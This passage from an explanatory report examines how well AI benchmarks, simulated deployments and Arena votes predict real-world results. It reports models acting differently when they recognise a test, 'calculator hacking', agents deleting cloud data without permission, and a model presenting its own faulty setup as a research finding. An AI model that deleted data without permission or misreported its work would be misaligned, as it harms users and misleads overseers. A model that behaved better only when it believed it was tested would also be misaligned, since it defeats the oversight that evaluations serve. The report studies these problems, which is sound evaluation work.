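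If we calculate the same kind of interval for every forecast, the intervals contain the actual rate for about 11 of the 20 behaviours. We would expect 19 if the intervals accounted for all of the error.

### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation

The forecasts could be wrong for two reasons. Users might have had different conversations with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, or the simulation might not have reproduced the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own real conversations. With F for the original forecast, S for the rate in this second simulation and P for the actual rate,

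P/F = (P/S) × (S/F)

The ratio P/S compares the same model on the same kind of traffic inside and outside the simulation, so it measures the error from an unfaithful environment. The two simulations in S/F differ only in whose conversations they use, so that ratio measures the effect of changed conversations. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

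Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since changed it, but have not reported new ChatGPT forecasts that would show whether it was the cause. Tools are a harder problem because the result of a web search or a command depends on the state of the outside world at that moment, which a simulation cannot easily restore. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead would risk the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

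Comparisons between two models are less affected when the environment distorts both models' rates equally, as with the stable errors in the vaccination survey. For harassment, the simulations gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which were 33% and 42% too low. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than 36.5 was. The same adjustment makes some of the other forecasts worse, and across the nine kinds of harmful content with published figures, it would have reduced the average error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

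For coding agents, the team tried using another language model to simulate the tools. This model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to identify the real one. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, which is close to chance. This is good evidence that the continuations looked realistic, but a realistic-looking simulation can still produce the wrong rate of a rare behaviour.

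The smaller role of changed conversations is encouraging, but the study measured it over a short period. The old conversations ended on January 31, 2026, and the new ones ran from March 12 to March 26, so users had little time to find new uses for GPT-5.4. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed between one model and the next. OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's instructions could explain some of this weekly variation. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations would have improved their forecasts.

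### Failures that nobody was looking for

The third step, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, depends on something like the rule of three. If a behaviour never occurs in 700,000 real replies, the upper limit on its rate is about 0.0004%. But an auditor may overlook a behaviour that occurs only once or twice. Williams and colleagues therefore assumed that their audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. This requires an expected count of 20 instead of three, which raises the limit to 20/700,000, or about 0.003%.

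The team's audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new behaviour. This shows that no new behaviour occurs more often than the limit only if the audit finds everything that appears ten times. The only evidence that it does is a single case, in which the audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was fairly common.

Simulating deployment is unlikely to catch very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest failure rate the method can practically detect at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so evaluators still need tests that deliberately provoke such failures.

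### When a model recognises a test

Test items can also differ from real requests by looking like a test. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its results will understate how often it fails in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the requests it takes to be real and in 0.2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises every test item and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its failure rate is 0.2% in the test and 0.96% in use. A test with 10,000 items would give a confidence interval of about 0.1% to 0.3%, which excludes the failure rate in use.

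Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using GPT-5.2:

- They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test.
- They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
- They searched the reasoning for "metagaming", a broader category that includes any thought about how the model will be graded or monitored.

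| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The conventional tests included SWE-bench and the AIME mathematics exam. The model seems to have recognised them as tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. In most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

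A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and noticing one may not change its behaviour. On AIME, recognition could hardly affect the score much, since a model cannot solve a problem just by knowing that it comes from an exam. On safety tests, though, the model can choose the behaviour that it expects the grader to want. The study used a language model to judge how far thoughts about being tested had influenced decisions, and it reported much more influence in alignment tests than in real conversations. But this is an interpretation of the tested model's written reasoning. Changing the cues and checking whether the behaviour also changed would be a stronger test.

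Simulations may become easier to recognise as models improve. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's count is 53% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the two counts are treated as independent. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

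If Astra behaved well because it knew it was being tested, the improvement might not carry over to real work. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks on which neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. Test recognition is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement, although Astra may have recognised tests without writing that down. The same document reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

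### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. On average, the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%.

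Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the analysis to five models. WildChat rates and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a log scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. A confidence interval would not reveal errors this large. If the grader flags a behaviour in 100 of 100,000 replies, the interval extends only about 20% on each side of the measured rate.

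Few of the public conversations in WildChat involve tools or long tasks, and the errors for behaviours that do were about 37 times as large as for the rest. But GPT-5.1's calculator hacking still showed up with WildChat, at a rate close to the real one. Old conversations can expose a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it, and ordinary arithmetic questions may have been enough here.

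### How much users' requests change

WildChat also records when and roughly where people sent their messages, so researchers can use it to study changes in traffic. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) created 192 situations in which they tested a model on prompts from a later period, a different group of users or a different place than its training prompts. Using a framework they call LENS, they compared two versions of the same model in each situation. One was trained on the original kind of prompt, and the other, the "oracle", was trained on prompts from the same source as the test. GPT-4o judged which version gave the better reply.

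The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the share of comparisons that the model with the original training lost to the oracle, not a 73% fall in accuracy. A reply counts as a loss whether it is useless or only slightly worse. The average also combines very different results. Similarity in the table is the MAUVE score, which compares two collections of text. Random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96.

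| What changed | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The prompts clearly changed over the 13 months of data. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read, later prompts were longer and had more detailed formatting instructions. The gap between old and new prompts widened with time, and models with older training lost more often. But on average they won almost as many comparisons as they lost, so the practical harm from the delay seems modest.

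The results for user groups are harder to interpret. Prompts differed less between user groups than between time periods, yet losses were twice as frequent, so the measured difference in prompts cannot fully explain them. The way the study built its training sets may be part of the explanation. In the time comparisons, the oracle trained on all earlier prompts as well as new ones, so it shared much of its training data with the other model, while the two models in the group comparisons shared none. Heavy users also sent many near-copies of the same prompt, so their oracle may have trained on prompts almost identical to those in the test, in which case some of its advantage would come from contamination.

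The study's models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each one's final training used a narrow set of prompts. A large commercial model trains on a much wider range of requests and should be less sensitive to a change of users. LENS is therefore better evidence that traffic changes than of how much those changes harm the performance of today's leading models. The closest available figure for leading models comes from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, to which changed conversations contributed a factor of at most about 2.5 over a gap of only several weeks.

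## Test scores and results in use: software and medical advice

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT used the same graders before and after each release, so it could not show whether a flagged reply had harmed anyone. To find that out, researchers have to measure the outcome as well as the score. Outcomes take longer to measure than scores and usually need people to judge them, so few studies measure both. Some of the most useful of these studies cover software, where the outcome is whether a project accepts a change, and medical advice, where the outcome is whether people choose the right care.

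### Would the project accept the patch?

Even if a patch passes SWE-bench's tests, a project's maintainers review it before deciding whether to add it to the code. They may send it back because it breaks another feature or is hard for other programmers to read. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has published two studies of how many patches would pass such a review.

In the first, from 2025, METR's own staff reviewed the work of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 tasks. The human developers' versions of these changes averaged more than 500 lines. The model passed the tests on about 38% of the tasks, but none of its patches was fit to merge into the project's code as it stood. With only 18 tasks, the true share of mergeable patches could still be as high as 15%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

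In the second study, published in March 2026, METR paid four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. The tasks were much smaller, averaging about 17 changed lines. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

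METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. This is the right correction if maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the models' true rates are lower than the corrected ones. The acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the correction and 24.2 points below it afterward (95% interval 18.9 to 29.5). These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would merge their patches on 23%, or 33% after the correction. The usual interval for a score of 58% on all 500 tasks in Verified extends 4.3 points on each side, less than a fifth of the corrected gap.

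Some of the rejected patches passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem. Others fixed it but broke something else, were long-winded, or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

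| Model | Patches that passed the tests and went to review | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Most tasks in Verified take a person between a few minutes and a few hours, so METR had to extrapolate to get some of these figures. The difference between 50 and 8 minutes is still hard to dismiss, although the difference between 2 and 4 minutes means little.

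### How certain is the 24-point gap?

METR calculated its interval by resampling the patches but kept the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human patches fixed. That rate comes from only 47 patches, and its Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%. Repeating the correction with 54% and 80% gives gaps of about 16 and 29 points, respectively.

The choice of projects matters more. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so nobody can tell whether pytest's code is harder to contribute to or its reviewer was stricter. Reviews by the same person are a cluster, like questions on the same reading passage. If the three projects were a random sample of all projects, the estimated average gap across all projects would be 28 points, plus or minus 33. The study is good evidence of a large gap in these three projects, but it provides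 little evidence of the gap's size in others.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR did not choose these patches at random, and the exact confidence interval for one in 27 extends to 19%. If maintainers would accept 19% of the failing patches, the corrected gap would shrink to about 12 points. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in Verified, so the true figure may well be higher than one in 27.

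The models also had only one attempt, while human contributors can revise a patch after the maintainers comment on it. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the quality problems, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The study therefore doesn't establish what current models could do with feedback, but it does show that a 60% score on Verified should not be taken to mean that a model solves 60% of real issues.

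There is little evidence on whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, it widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### More code, but few more releases

After a patch is merged, more work remains before it becomes part of a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the whole process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined the site's public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026.

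They matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been about equally active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete a task alone. The table shows activity after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

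| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

The tools increased commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Lines of code would be the most misleading way to judge the tools. The pattern was the same for autocomplete alone, which increased lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

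Even released software may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces: the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen sharply in two of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

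Because the study was not an experiment, other causes could affect its results. For instance, developers may adopt an AI tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI and looked for differences between the matched developers before adoption. A burst of work would also raise every measure in the table, so it does not explain the steady decline from lines of code to releases well. Delay explains it better, because a project has to be written before it can be released. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly.

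Randomised experiments avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to adopt a tool, but their results go out of date quickly. In a METR trial from early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% less productive. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Other studies that Demirer and colleagues cite found productivity gains of 35% to 40%.

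### Two models with nearly equal index scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. A buyer might hope that this would remove the quirks of any one benchmark. Epoch AI has also tested models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI models' work by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the study covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

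The 65% is itself a proxy, because work that meets most of its requirements can still be unusable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Such a report could earn most of the marks and still mislead a reader who trusted its conclusion.

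The choice of tasks also made the models look worse. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch has now partly automated that step. If evaluators remove each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the remaining tasks, however much work they take over.

In November 2026, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were almost tied at the top of the index, but Fable scored 82% on the work and Astra 65%.

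A difference of 17 points could be decisive for an employer, but it comes from very few tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, the 95% confidence interval around a 17-point lead excludes zero only if the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation below about 25 points. A model that won some tasks easily and lost others could have the same average lead by chance. Marks within a task are also not independent, so scoring many requirements per task does not make up for having few tasks.

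One reason for the discrepancy may be that a single index hides differences between kinds of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, among the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164, partly because of a record mathematics score, but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. The software engineering comparison is more relevant to someone choosing a model for programming.

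The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test that uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each model's work with that of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark was released. With 240 projects, the confidence interval for Fable 5's score runs from about 11% to 20%. The same model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. The two tests cover different work, so the gap between the scores is not a measurement error, but it shows that a high score in one field does not guarantee a high score in another.

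### Medical advice from a chatbot

In software, the person who reviews a model's work is usually an expert. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually are not, and they also have to decide what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK to test what difference this makes. Their paper, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, has since been published in *Nature Medicine*.

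Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about a person with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in at most 34.5% of cases, and the control group did so in 47%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 2.13.

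The 60-point gap is in identifying the illness, which matters less than choosing the right level of care, because a person who goes to hospital in time may come to no harm from having guessed the wrong illness. The models alone chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, and the people using them did so in at most 44.2%, no better than the control group. This gap of 12 points is much smaller, mainly because the models themselves were not very good at this question. A licensing exam that tests diagnosis would not have revealed that weakness.

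The conversations failed at two points. People often left out important facts, as patients do with doctors, and the models did not always ask for them. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations. In about half of those, the participant then left it out of their final answer. The models typically suggested a little over two conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and the participant had no good way to choose between them.

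Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. An evaluator who relied on them would have a large, cheap sample and a narrow interval around an estimate that was too high for real people.

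The participants were not ill, so the trial measured decisions about imaginary patients and not anyone's health. It also used only ten scenarios. Adding participants would make the result for those ten more precise, but would not show how people would manage with other symptoms. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. The trial is still strong evidence that a medical test score can't replace a test with users, but its percentages should not be applied to the chatbots of late 2026.

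A later study had a better result with one of the same models. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which carried out the work with OpenAI. Clinicians with the AI tool, which was built on GPT-4o, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool read the clinician's notes and raised a warning when it detected a possible mistake, so users did not have to decide when to ask or how to describe the case.

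The users in that study were trained clinicians, so it does not contradict the British trial. It suggests that how people use a model can matter as much as the model's accuracy. But the final outcome was less clear than the proxy. About 4% of patients in each group later said they did not feel better, with no statistically significant difference between the groups.

### Why a proxy can rise while the outcome stands still

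A test can leave out part of what the outcome requires. The share of useful results is then

share of useful results = share that pass the test × share of passes that meet the other requirements

A higher test score may not improve the outcome if a smaller share of the correct answers can be used. Suppose a bookkeeping firm's model gives the correct figure in 80% of its answers, and the tax office accepts the return in 75% of those cases because the rest have the figure on the wrong form. Customers then get an accepted return 60% of the time. A new model gets 90% of the figures right but chooses the correct form in only two thirds of those cases. The test score rises by 10 points, with an interval of less than 3 points on each side, but customers still get an accepted return 60% of the time.

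Similarly, in METR's study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests with 60 patches, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly changed. Many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. The newer model's patches were still better in one sense that the acceptance rate did not capture, because badly written code that works is usually easier to fix than code that doesn't.

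The outcome can also depend on another step that the model does not speed up or improve. If a firm's one accountant can check 60 tax returns a day, the firm will not file any more returns when a model drafts 200 a day instead of 100. A stricter test of the drafts' quality would not reveal this problem, because the drafts may all be excellent.

Demirer and colleagues use a less rigid version of this idea, in which more code can partly make up for limited human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how far it can do so. At zero, a stage needs the two in fixed proportions, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other. They estimate a value of 0.25, which is low. For a single stage where code and human effort start with equal weight, this gives

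output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both set to 1 before the AI tools arrived. The exponent of −3 corresponds to the elasticity of 0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. An unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26. But if human effort also doubles, output reaches 2.3. The equal weights are only an illustration, and real software passes through several such stages.

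The medical trial had both problems. When tested alone, the models did not have to get the facts from a patient, whereas participants had to supply those facts and choose among the model's suggestions. A model that was better at diagnosis could not help a participant who left out the decisive symptom or disregarded the answer.

An evaluator can add a requirement that the test omitted, such as a review of code quality. If the limit is in a later step, the evaluator needs to measure what happens when people use the result. Users' approval of a reply is easier to collect, but like the test score, it is a proxy for that outcome.

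### When a proxy is good enough

Nobody can run a clinical trial or hire maintainers for every new model, and METR does not suggest giving up benchmarks. A proxy that is far from the outcome may still be useful if it predicts that outcome. The large vaccination survey, for instance, badly overestimated uptake but still ranked the states fairly well. Psychologists call a test's ability to predict later performance its *predictive validity*.

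To show that test scores predict results in use, researchers would need a score and a measured outcome for a fair number of models. They would fit the relationship on some of the models and then predict the outcomes for the rest. A high correlation alone would not be enough, because newer models tend to have higher scores and better outcomes, so a model's release date might predict its usefulness just as well. A buyer choosing between two current models also needs the relationship to hold among models released at about the same time.

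In METR's time horizons, the ranking of the five models by tests has a correlation of only 0.46 with their ranking by maintainers, largely because GPT-5 is second by tests but joint last by maintainers. With five models and such rough estimates, the true correlation could be much higher or close to zero. The freelance results give the benchmarks some support, since Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on both the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch's October results are also consistent with the benchmarks, since two models with similar index scores did equally well on its work, but its November results are not.

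Another approach is to combine scores statistically. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that many flawed benchmarks can together give a good estimate of an ability, because their errors average out. Kearns fits a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its underlying abilities, and its benchmark scores reflect those abilities plus measurement error. On data from a public leaderboard, this statistical model predicted scores on benchmarks not used in the fitting better than existing methods based on language model size.

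This is useful evidence that the scores reflect something more general than the individual tests. But averaging removes only errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. If every medical benchmark gives the model a complete description of the patient, none of them tests how it handles an incomplete one, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't help. Kearns predicts scores on other tests, so data on outcomes would still be needed to show that an ability estimate predicts results in use.

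Benchmark authors seldom collect such data. Bean and colleagues reviewed the papers for 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. For example, researchers disagree about what makes a model "harmless". Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, even though the reviewers counted modest evidence, such as an argument that the items resembled users' requests.

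In a review of conference papers up to 2024, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Practice may have changed since then. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers agreed only moderately well on how to classify the same paper.

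## Votes and thumbs-up ratings as measures of quality

Since outcomes are slow and expensive to measure, developers also ask users which replies they prefer. Giving this feedback takes seconds, and so many users do it that the scores can be very precise. But users may like a reply that is wrong, or dislike one that is correct but unwelcome.

### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena is a public website, open since April 2023, that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Its operators later renamed it LMArena, then Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better reply or a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

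A simple share of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength ξ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena publishes them on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If A leads B by d points,

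P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In late November 2026, the weekly report of the ratings by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), *AI大模型周榜* (2026), listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. A 7-point lead means voters would prefer Carbon's reply to Argon's 51% of the time. Another Gemini model shared 18th place with 1490 points, and Carbon would beat it only 55% of the time. Two models can therefore be many places apart on the leaderboard even though voters find them almost equally good.

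The interval around a rating narrows with the square root of the number of votes, as it does for a benchmark score with the number of questions. If a model faces evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known, the 95% interval extends about 681/√n points on each side after n votes. For Claude Fable 5, which had 17,799 votes in August 2026, that gives 5.1 points. IT之家 reported a published figure of 6 points that month and 5 points in September, when the model had 27,189 votes. The published intervals are wider partly because the opponents' ratings are also uncertain.

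These intervals account for chance in which votes are collected from the same kind of visitor making the same kind of request. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' judgements. But visitors choose whether to vote, and nobody knows how closely their requests match those of a particular company's customers.

The mix of requests can also change. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these chats contain longer and harder requests, and more programming. The new votes favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms to its regression to correct both biases.

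Preference is also a poor guide to factual accuracy. In July 2026, Arena compared its preference scores with a new factuality score and found only a weak positive correlation. This doesn't mean that voters like false statements, because a model that refuses to give any information makes no factual errors, and voters have good reason to mark it down.

### Length and formatting

In August 2024, the site's operators, a research group called LMSYS, investigated why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked above stronger ones. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they added the style of the replies to the Bradley-Terry regression. For each vote they calculated

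length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and made similar calculations for headings, bold text and lists. The regression then estimated the effect of each feature alongside the models' strengths. After LMSYS had put the features on a common scale, length had a coefficient of 0.249, while none of the others exceeded 0.031. If the common scale is in standard deviations, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. That is the equivalent of a 43-point lead.

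After an adjustment for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Both rankings used the same votes, so no one could have predicted these changes from the intervals on the original ratings.

The corrected ranking may still be wrong. LMSYS points out that length and quality may be correlated, for example when a reply is longer because it explains its reasoning. The correction would then remove some real differences in quality. A stronger test would be to randomly show voters long and short versions of the same answer.

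### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also raise its rating by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google in comparisons sampled from the site between January and March 2025. Meta ran its tests shortly before releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

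This practice can raise a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's score differs from the true rating by chance, and the developer picks the one with the most luck. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the average gain is

gain = c × standard error

where c is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. The published interval contains the true rating only if no variant's score is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance of that is about 0.975 to the power N. The table uses the approximate standard errors for evenly matched opponents, 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

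| Equal variants tested | c | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Interval contains the true rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 28% |

With 27 equal variants, then, a nominal 95% interval would miss the true rating about half the time.

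Singh and colleagues report larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Arena's operators object that these figures come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

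The operators also argue that the gain fades as new votes arrive, which is true when the variants are equally good. Suppose the highest-scoring of 27 such variants starts with 3,000 votes and a lucky gain of 13 points. After another 24,000 votes, the first 3,000 make up only a ninth of the total, and the gain shrinks to about 1.4 points.

Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by secretly submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the two intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who could discard the lower score would benefit from that noise.

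If the variants really differ, the gain does not fade. Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097 in the same study. Arena considers this a benefit of private testing because it helps developers find their best model. But the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best for other purposes, and the developer may not even release it. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". The original rating may have been accurate for that model, but it did not apply to the version that people could download, which the operators then added.

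Developers whose models appear often also receive more of the visitors' requests, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and is graded by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style requests without improving similarly elsewhere.

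### Two votes out of 57,477

Even with honest votes and no private testing, first place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a historical set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing only two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

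In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because each vote moves a rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 95% predicted chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating 19 times as much as a win raises it.

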